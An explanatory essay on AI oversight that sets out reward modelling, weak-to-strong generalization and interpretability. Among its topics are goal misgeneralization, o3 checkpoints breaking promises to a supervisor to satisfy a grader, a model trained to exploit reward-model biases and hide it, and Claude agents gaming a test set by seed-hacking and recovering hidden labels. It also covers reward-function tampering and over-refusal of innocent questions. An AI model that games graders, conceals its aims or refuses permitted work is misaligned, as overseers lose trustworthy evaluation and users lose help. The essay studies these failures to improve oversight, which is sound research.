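# Inferring what a superhuman AI system pursues from reward models and interpretability

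## The problem and the tools

Developers often train an AI system, called the policy, using a second network, called a reward model, that scores how good each output is. Reward models usually learn to predict which of two outputs human reviewers will mark as better. In a separate line of research, called interpretability, researchers try to work out what a network is computing from the numbers inside it. Under one proposal for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, researchers would build a reward model that judges better than people do and use it, together with readings of the policy's internal states, to find out what the policy is pursuing. "Superhuman" here means better than the best available people at a stated task, such as chess or code review, but not necessarily at other tasks.

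*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the kind of case that motivates the proposal. An assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and its reviewers cannot reliably tell whether the program follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same difficulty and notes that models already generate vast amounts of code.

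Suppose a reward model gives this program a high score. The program may be good, and the score may reflect merits that the reviewers missed. Or it may only look like programs that reviewers used to prefer, with clear comments and a tidy layout. The assistant may have written it to serve the user or to obtain the score, and if the score tracks quality, both motives can produce the same code. The reviewers cannot understand the program, so they cannot settle either question by reading it.

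### From comparisons to scores

The standard recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that assigns each item a hidden strength and treats every human choice as a noisy sign of it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the version in common use. If a reward model gives two answers to the same prompt the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers A is

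$$P(A > B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores two answers 3.2 and 1.7, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that the reviewer picks the first. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the reviewer actually chose, which is about 0.20 for the first answer and about 1.70 for the second. Over many comparisons, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the total penalty small. The network is generally a language model with one small layer on top that turns its final internal state into a single number.

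*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. Reviewers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 103.2 and 101.7 would give the same 0.82, so a score of 3.2 is informative only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The formula predicts which answer a reviewer will choose, not whether the code is secure. A reward model trained this way could still judge better than its reviewers, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

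Once the reward model exists, the policy writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi$ the policy. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Developers include it because a policy that optimises the score without restraint tends to over-optimise, raising the score after the answers have stopped improving. In the basic algorithms the score acts as a multiplier on a change to the weights: a good result makes the action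 that preceded it more probable. The policy does not ordinarily see the number while it writes.

### What designers want, what the reward model rewards, what the policy pursues

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) describes reward models as proxies. Designers hope that a policy that accumulates reward will do what they intended. But the reward may not match their intention, and the policy may not learn to pursue the reward.

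*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a constructed example in which the learned reward can differ from what the evaluator intended. A human evaluator judges four blocks of code and doesn't notice that one contains a vulnerability. Several reward functions fit the evaluator's feedback exactly, and one of them gives positive reward for vulnerabilities. Further training on the same four judgements could not distinguish the good function from the bad one. The ambiguity would have disappeared if the evaluator had noticed the vulnerability, but in the million-line program we should expect some flaws to go unnoticed.

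The best-known demonstration of the other failure comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned nothing. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The reward matched what the researchers intended, but the agent had learned to pursue something else. They call the training reward the "intended objective" and the reward the agent appears to optimise the "behavioural objective". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, so it arose largely because the original levels left the goal ambiguous.

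The behaviour could also mean either that the agent had learned to move right or that it had learned to head for the tall wall beside which the coin used to stand. The researchers needed further experiments to favour the first reading. The part of the system that chose actions and the part that predicted future reward had also learned different proxies.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal misspecification" for a mismatch between intention and reward, and "goal misgeneralization" for a goal that looks right during training but turns out wrong afterwards. It notes that both can occur in the same system, which seems likely enough with a learned reward model. The designers of the coding assistant want secure programs, the reward model may reward programs that reviewers find no fault in, and the policy may pursue passing tests. On most everyday tasks, all three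 goals would favour the same code.

### Why training on a reward need not produce a reward-seeker

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a policy trained to maximise a score need not want the score, because reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens its routines for detecting and grabbing trash. Suppose the robot later learns of a button that would deliver the reward signal directly. Training has never strengthened a thought about obtaining the signal, so the robot has no particular reason to press the button.

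Turner has since given up part of the argument in a follow-up essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, conceding that language models already know what rewards are when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could occur early and be strengthened like any others. Turner still holds that training will not spontaneously make a system optimise the reward signal for its own sake, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But tampering is an extreme case, and Turner acknowledges that experiments had not tested the milder one, in which a model leaves the reward mechanism alone but chooses its actions because they score well.

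Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about how little the reward determines. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward-model score. Training favours any motivation that leads to high-reward behaviour, such as wanting reward itself, wanting something in the distant future and scoring well in order to be deployed, or having a patchwork of narrow drives, each suited to some part of training. An agent that wants to write correct code scores slightly lower, because some tests are wrong and it could get more reward by passing those too. Which motivations emerge then depends on factors other than the reward, such as which are simplest to represent and what the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

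Whether a given policy seeks reward therefore has to be tested by experiment, and there is now some direct evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a policy reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and trained two copies of each on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. They then gave the copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late checkpoint, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for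 the other copy. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The run included no safety training, and the upward trend appeared on only some tasks, so the results do not estimate how a released product would behave. They also do not refute Turner's main claim, because the method cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other aim. But they show that training can make a policy more sensitive to what it infers about the grader's preferences, and that ordinary behaviour would not reveal this when the grader and designers agree.

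Cheating on a test is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than it appears. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, that a model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about reward, while a reward-seeker may not misbehave at all.

### Reading a network from the inside

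If behaviour fits several goals equally well, examining the network's internals might help distinguish between them. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Everything the network computes about an input passes through these activations, but reading them one at a time rarely helps. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a single neuron in a vision model that responds to both cats and ships. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons.

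A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a chosen fact, such as whether a passage of code contains a security flaw. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that fact. Poor accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent. Burns and colleagues found that simple linear probes averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks where retraining the whole network on the same labels gave 82%, so the linear probes missed some of what the network could use. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a successful probe can pick up information that plays no part in producing the network's output. Probes also need labelled examples, which are scarce in the cases reviewers cannot judge.

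A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set, up to 34 million in one study. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and try to name it. One feature in that study responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in pictures, and weakly to other famous bridges. This method can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, researchers have to label the features instead of the examples (*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, 2024), and there is no settled way to check that a name is right. Using other language models to name the features and check the names may compound the errors.

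The logit lens is a technique for language models that takes less compute. A language model ends by converting its last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows the word the model would favour if it stopped at each one and how that guess develops. Readings from early layers are often noise, because training fitted the conversion only to the last layer. An aim that doesn't affect the next few words may not show up at all.

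All of these methods observe the network, whereas an intervention changes its activations and tests whether its behaviour changes. Steering strengthens or suppresses a feature, and patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives a clear example. Researchers had taught a model that reward models make certain errors, which the researchers had invented, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They had also trained the model to exploit such errors. When the model wrote an omelette recipe that included chocolate, features connected with reward-model biases were active. The researchers switched those features on and off and established that they were a cause of the model adding chocolate. Interventions like this provide the strongest evidence available from these tools, though a feature that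 causes one behaviour may not amount to a goal.

### The proposal and its two unknowns

A better judge might be built from what strong models already know. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code follows the user's instructions, so weak human supervision would only need to draw out this knowledge. They measure success by how much of the gap the strong model closes between its weak supervisor's performance and its own best. Ideally, developers would turn the resulting capability, such as recognising a backdoor, into a reward model and use it to train other systems. The wider plan that Burns and colleagues adopt then uses interpretability and adversarial testing to check that the trained system is aligned.

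To infer from all this what the assistant was pursuing when it wrote the program, an investigator has to find out what the judge rewards and what the assistant aims at. Both are hard to determine. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), most reward models are black boxes that return a score or a critique with no explanation a person could inspect. Some designs split the score into parts such as helpfulness and correctness, but the designers choose those parts in advance. Prasad and colleagues trace a deeper problem to the data, because a highly flexible reward model can fit a limited set of human judgements in many ways that give different results on new cases. The assistant's aims are also hard to infer from its outputs. Yu and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour, so there is no unique way to recover a reward function from that behaviour.

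Each of the two unknowns also makes the other harder to resolve. Suppose internal readings suggested that the assistant was tracking whatever the judge tracks. That would be reassuring if the judge rewarded secure code and alarming if it rewarded code whose flaws are hard to see, and an investigator who did not know the judge's criteria could not tell which. Knowing the criteria would not be enough either, since the assistant might satisfy them for its own reasons. The judge is also a strong model, built from the same kind of network as the system it scores. Burns and colleagues assume that such models, before any further training, have no long-term goals and do not deceive, but they say this should be verified, which would mean applying the same tools to the judge.

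## Training and checking a reward model that judges better than people

A reward model trained on people's labels might judge better than those people if their mistakes cancel out, or if the model already knows more than they do and needs the labels only to learn what they are asking for. It might also learn without labels, from its own knowledge or from something other than a person that settles which answer is right, such as a proof checker. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, with uneven success. The result is also hard to check, because the usual test compares the model's judgments with those of the people it is supposed to surpass.

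### When reviewers' mistakes cancel out

Reviewers often disagree because they work under time pressure, come from different cultural backgrounds and judge ambiguous cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating their preferences as ground truth. Some of the disagreement is noise, which is the easiest kind of error to reduce. Suppose each reviewer picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three reviewers is then right 78% of the time, a vote of five 84% and a vote of eleven 92%. A reward model trained on single labels from many reviewers can smooth out noise in a similar way, so it could be more accurate than every individual reviewer even without any information they lack.

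Averaging reviewers' judgments does not remove the mistakes they share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reviewer may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If 70% of reviewers accept a confident wrong answer, a majority of eleven reviewers will accept it 92% of the time. Averaging therefore suits tasks on which reviewers are right more often than not and make mistakes for different reasons. It helps little with the million-line program, where most reviewers would probably miss the same subtle flaw.

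### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues studied a more ambitious route, called weak-to-strong generalization. In 2023 they had no superhuman model for people to supervise, so they put a small model in the place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels and treated its performance as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

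$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the same test. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels scores 1.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion which of two answers is more helpful. The teacher agreed with the dataset's labels 74.03% of the time, and the student agreed 75.74% of the time. The ceiling was 79.34%, the larger model's score when trained directly on those labels. The student therefore recovered 1.71 of the 5.31 points between teacher and ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.32.

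The ratio is misleading when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. In another of their runs, the teacher scored 71.05% and the ceiling was 71.31%. One student reached 73.80%, which is a modest improvement but gives a PGR above 10.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues got poor results for reward modelling. On the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the student usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when teacher and student were close in size. They got better results on a collection of language tasks by adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, however, larger students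 recovered less of the gap from a given teacher, which is discouraging for supervising ever stronger systems. Burns and colleagues concluded that simply training on human-level labels would not be enough to align superhuman models.

This approach relies on the student already having a good internal representation of what the teacher is trying to label. It also helps if the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the truth. Errors that look random to the student give it little to copy, but a consistent preference for longer answers is easy to learn.

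Some teachers are reliable on only part of a task. The 2024 paper *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* used human supervision only on the easier problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions graded by difficulty, to train an evaluator that scored attempts at the harder ones. When the evaluator re-ranked 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a 500-question test. This method suits subjects, such as mathematics, in which the standard for a good answer stays the same as the problems get harder. It is less suited to very large programs, because some of their flaws arise only from the way many parts interact, and an evaluator trained on small programs would have had no examples of them.

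### What nine automated researchers recovered

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had reached a much higher figure, in work described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and let them share findings and code. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

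Several of the agents' methods combine the teacher's labels with information from inside the student. One, which scored 0.93, trains a probe without labels to find a direction in the student's activations that behaves like truth. It then picks training examples mostly from those on which the probe and the teacher agree. It later adjusts the student's weights so that its predictions become confident and stay the same when the two responses are swapped. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student agrees. It corrects the labels accordingly, retrains the student, and repeats with the improved student's predictions.

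A PGR of 0.97 means the student did nearly as well as the same small model trained on the dataset's own labels. Those labels record human preferences, so the result does not show a model judging better than people. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues accept that this effectively turned the test set into a tuning set. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that happened to score best, or by changing one prediction at a time and using the change in score to recover hidden labels. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such tricks.

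Tests on new data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The researchers applied two methods that the agents had developed on chat to mathematics and code, adjusting the methods' settings but not their design. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice what the human-tuned methods recovered on code. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

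So far, the large gains have appeared only in small models. In a production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and preference data, one method raised accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78 on chat. Neither account mentions a production trial of the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that they elicited the larger model's opinions poorly, since they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

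The agents' success also depended on a score that someone could compute. In a follow-up paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set such agents to work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. PGR requires correct labels for the ceiling, so nobody could calculate it for a judge that had surpassed people.

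### Drawing on what the model already knows

If the teacher's labels serve mainly to tell the student which concept to apply, a description of the task might be enough. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model, then trains the model on them. "Fit together" has two parts. The first is mutual predictability, the total log-probability that the model assigns to each label after seeing all the others:

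$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its proposed label and $D$ the whole labelled set. Suppose the examples are solutions to arithmetic problems. If the labels track correctness, the model can work out the pattern from most of them and predict the rest. Random labels give it no pattern to use. But labelling every solution "true" would also be highly predictable, so the second part, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. The method looks for labels that maximise

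$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method uses a search that starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, the search picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. To recover from a bad start, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, but less often as the search goes on.

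On tests of arithmetic and common misconceptions, the resulting models did as well as models trained on correct labels. On a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, they beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Because these results seemed suspiciously good, the researchers reran the experiments from files with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings on another model with separate code.

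The comparison with crowdworkers is limited evidence of superhuman judgement, because each training example had one person's label while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. A method could therefore win by reducing noise. A better test was to identify the man's post in a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The unsupervised model was right 80% of the time, the same as a model trained on the bloggers' own reports of their gender. The annotators were not necessarily the best people available, so "superhuman" applies loosely here. Still, the model used knowledge that the annotators lacked, without human labels to guide it.

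The same researchers designed a task that the method could not solve. They labeled a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. Accuracy was no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, notes that people still have to specify what they want, for example in a task description, and that the basic method cannot handle long inputs, which would include a million-line program.

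*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work, proving that they succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generates the data. In that sense, the supervision comes from the pretraining text. The result on common misconceptions is evidence that the most coherent labels don't simply reproduce what people commonly believe, at least for a 70-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were moderately worse than those from training on correct labels. On a harder question, "what an expert would approve of" might still be a more coherent pattern than "what is true".

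The method also works to some extent on production models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model built from production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from the reward model used for Claude Opus 4, so they show only how another reward model rated the assistants.

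### Learning from ordinary text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained a reward model without judgements of any kind. They split passages of mathematical web text in two and used the Bradley–Terry loss to train the model to score each opening's true continuation above continuations from other passages in the same batch. With 32 passages in a batch, each opening has one right continuation and 31 wrong ones, so a small amount of text yields many comparisons.

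After 11 million tokens of text, which is very little by current standards, accuracy on a standard test of reward models had risen by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points on mathematics. Accuracy on safety questions also improved, although the text was about mathematics. The gain on mathematics depended heavily on how difficult the comparisons were. When the researchers allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence, many of the wrong continuations came from the same document and were harder to rule out. This produced the 16.1-point gain, compared with 4.6 points when they cut only between sentences.

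The benefits for training a policy are less clear. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 26.8% of the MATH test before reinforcement learning and 42.0% after training against Fan and colleagues' reward model. Training against a control reward model, which had learned nothing from the web text, raised the score to 39.9%, so most of the improvement did not come from the learned judgement. An 8-billion-parameter policy went from 42.3% to 43.7%, compared with 42.8% for the control. The new reward model beat the control in all four settings, but by less than a percentage point in two of them.

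This approach suits domains with plenty of good text and few reliable reviewers. The reward model learns to recognise what careful writers would write next. That might make it a better judge than a hurried reviewer, but nothing in the training makes it a better judge than the writers.

### Exact checkers and self-play

In some domains a program can determine which answer is right. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody needs to understand the argument, however long or strange it is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Unit tests check code in a similar way, but less completely, because they cover only the cases someone thought to write. In the automated-researcher study, agents wrote and ran tests on the code they were supposed to be judging. The researchers counted this as cheating because it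 bypassed the teacher they wanted to study, but running tests would be sensible for a developer who wants a good judge of code.

Board games also provide exact results, because the rules determine who won. A program plays against itself, and a network learns to predict the winner from each position in the game. As the program improves, its games become better evidence about which positions are good, so the predictions improve too. The part of a chess network that makes these predictions, its value head, can judge positions better than any grandmaster without being trained on human judgements.

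Of all the routes, program-based checking has the best record of going beyond people, but it applies to the fewest tasks. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) observes that reinforcement learning with program-based checkers has driven progress in mathematics and code but cannot reach open-ended tasks. A checker might prove that the million-line program never reads memory it should not, but it cannot check whether the program does what the user wanted, because nobody has written that down formally.

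### Comparing the judge with answers that arrive later

A reward model's raw score has no absolute meaning, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating the model by its accuracy on comparisons it has not seen, its calibration, and the behaviour of the policies trained with it. When a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% chance that reviewers will prefer an answer, they prefer it about 70% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of accuracy than the previous version. It uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing existing ones, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Its scores correlate closely with how useful the reward models are in practice.

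Once a judge is more accurate than the people who supplied the labels, scoring it against those labels can penalise it for being right. Suppose human labels are correct 80% of the time, the judge is correct 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 76% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 77% of the time. The judge's measured accuracy is therefore 77%, while a reward model that copied the human labels, mistakes included, would score 100%.

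One way around this is to use questions whose answers become known only after the judging. A judge could rate forecasts before the events, or assess code before a long security audit. Similarly, in the blog-post test, the annotators' and the model's judgments were checked against the bloggers' own reports, which neither had seen. Such tests give the most direct evidence that a judge is better than people, because the results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the judge.

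Checking a judge against known answers covers only questions that get answered. A judge might do well on forecasts that resolve within a year and badly on those that take twenty. Audits reveal only the flaws that auditors can find, so a judge that missed a backdoor would be marked correct if nobody discovered it. Investigators also have to make sure that the judge did not see the answers during pretraining, which is easier for future events than for old exam papers.

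### Looking for contradictions

If a judge's verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and an investigator can find the contradiction without knowing the right answer. The investigator can swap the order of two answers, reword the request, or look for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Language models that compare answers directly often fail such tests. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which these models favoured an answer because of its position or gave preferences that formed no consistent ranking.

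Conventional reward models pass some of these tests automatically. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter and the rankings can't form a cycle. Rewording is a better test for them. *RMGAP* (2026) tested whether 24 reward models made the same judgements when the same user preference was worded differently. Models that output a single number tended to balance accuracy and consistency better than those that generate a written judgement, which showed a clearer trade-off between the two.

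Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that the human annotators' labels in the blog-post test were perfectly consistent and 60% accurate. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be just as consistent. The check also becomes weaker once developers train for consistency. Internal Coherence Maximization removes contradictions as it runs, and one of the automated researchers' best methods directly rewards predictions that stay consistent when the answers are swapped. For those judges, a lack of contradictions mostly shows that the training worked.

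### Changing the source of the preferences

A reward model may also have learned patterns specific to one dataset instead of a general idea of quality. Le and colleagues tested for this by training reward models on one preference dataset and evaluating them on others of the same broad kind. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with teachers and students from two model families. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset.

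| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Same student, limited drift | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Strong model, original labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

The student does reasonably well on HelpSteer3 but is right only 54% of the time on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50%. The weak labels explain only part of the drop, since the strong model trained on the original labels scores just 61%. A strong model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores 72.64%. Across all the transfers Le and colleagues tried, students trained directly on their teachers' labels scored an average of 6.37 points below a model trained on the target dataset. About 5.2 of those points would have been lost even with the original labels, and the weak labels account for about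 1.2.

The third row of the table shows a partial remedy. Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset damages general knowledge the student already had, so they penalized the student's activations for drifting far from those of a frozen copy. This raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by almost 7 points. A simple probe could also read preferences more accurately from the resulting activations, which fits their explanation. But a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with the same penalty still did worse on Anthropic Helpful than its teacher, at 56.82% against 59.43%.

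A low score on a new dataset is hard to interpret because datasets differ in what counts as a better answer. Several annotators graded the answers in HelpSteer3, whereas the UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. A reward model with a sound standard of helpfulness could score poorly on HelpSteer3 if it applied the standard of Anthropic Helpful, or the reverse.

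A high score is not conclusive either, because datasets can share a bias. In all three helpfulness sets, the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs, so a slight bias toward longer answers learned from one set would raise the score on the others. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had this problem with their automated researchers. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also passed tests on supposedly different data, because it contained the same patterns. All of these datasets also consist of comparisons that a person or an existing model could label. They can reveal that a reward model relies on narrow patterns, but they cannot show how it judges work that its reviewers are unable to assess.

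### Optimising harder against the judge

A reward model can pass all of these checks and still fail as a training signal. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* attributes this to an objective mismatch, in which developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but care about the policy it produces. Training a policy to score highly leads it to answers unlike any in the test set, including ones that the reward model overrates.

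The simplest way to study this is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising N selects more strongly for high scores. Suppose that each score is the answer's real quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve of the same width. The best-scoring of 4 answers will then average about 1.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean in score and 0.7 above it in quality. For the best of 32, the figures are about 2.9 and 1.5. Half of the gain in score comes from error, but quality keeps rising with N. Now suppose instead that errors are usually small and occasionally enormous. With enough answers to choose from, the chosen one will nearly always have an enormous error, and its quality will be only average. If the enormous errors tend to inflate the scores of bad answers, selection does worse than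 picking at random.

Fan and colleagues observed this kind of reversal. They trained two versions of their reward model, one with a penalty on very large scores and one without, and used each to pick among up to 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. With the penalty, accuracy rose as the number of answers grew and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small number of answers and then fell, eventually below that of choosing at random. This decline would have been hard to predict from a benchmark, since the version without the penalty gained 6.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 7.7 for the other, and gained slightly more than the other on the mathematics questions.

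Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure by changing the policy's weights, and a KL penalty limits this pressure by discouraging drift from the starting model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason to expect trouble on open-ended tasks, where quality has many aspects. When a single score represents all of them, training can end up optimizing only the aspect that affects the score most.

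The test is to increase the pressure step by step and check whether real quality rises with the score. This requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. Grade-school mathematics has an answer key, and where there is none, researchers sometimes use a second reward model that was not used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used this method to find a fault in a reward model for harmlessness. Policies trained to put harmlessness first began refusing innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but the second one penalised them.

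Anyone can see which of the two was right about yogurt. If two reward models disagreed about the million-line program, reviewers could use the disagreement to decide where to look, but they couldn't tell from it which model was right. If the models agreed, they might have made the same mistake, particularly if they came from similar pretrained models or learned from similar data.

Two judges from the same model family might share a bias in favour of their own kind of work. The first would then reward a policy built from the same model for writing the way it already does, and the second might well approve. This bias would be easiest to catch on tasks where people can still tell good work from bad, which seems to include some professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and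 none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

Even with a trustworthy measure of quality, the test covers only as much optimization pressure as the researchers apply. A reward model that works when choosing among 32 answers may fail over a long training run, or when a more capable policy finds errors in the reward model that a weaker policy could not find.

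## Finding out what a reward model rewards

Investigators want to find out what a reward model overrates before a policy in training does, because they cannot count on the policy to report it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a replication of Anthropic's model with a hidden objective, which exploits reward-model biases and conceals that it does so. Some methods for studying a reward model need only its scores, so outsiders can use them even when the developer keeps the weights secret. Others need access to the weights because they split the score into parts inside the network.

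### Turning scores into a written rubric

Developers sometimes grade answers with a language model that follows a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring. People can read and edit a rubric, but its writers have usually checked it against only a few human preferences. A reward model is trained on far more human choices, but nobody can read it. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that searches for the rubric that best reproduces a given reward model's choices.

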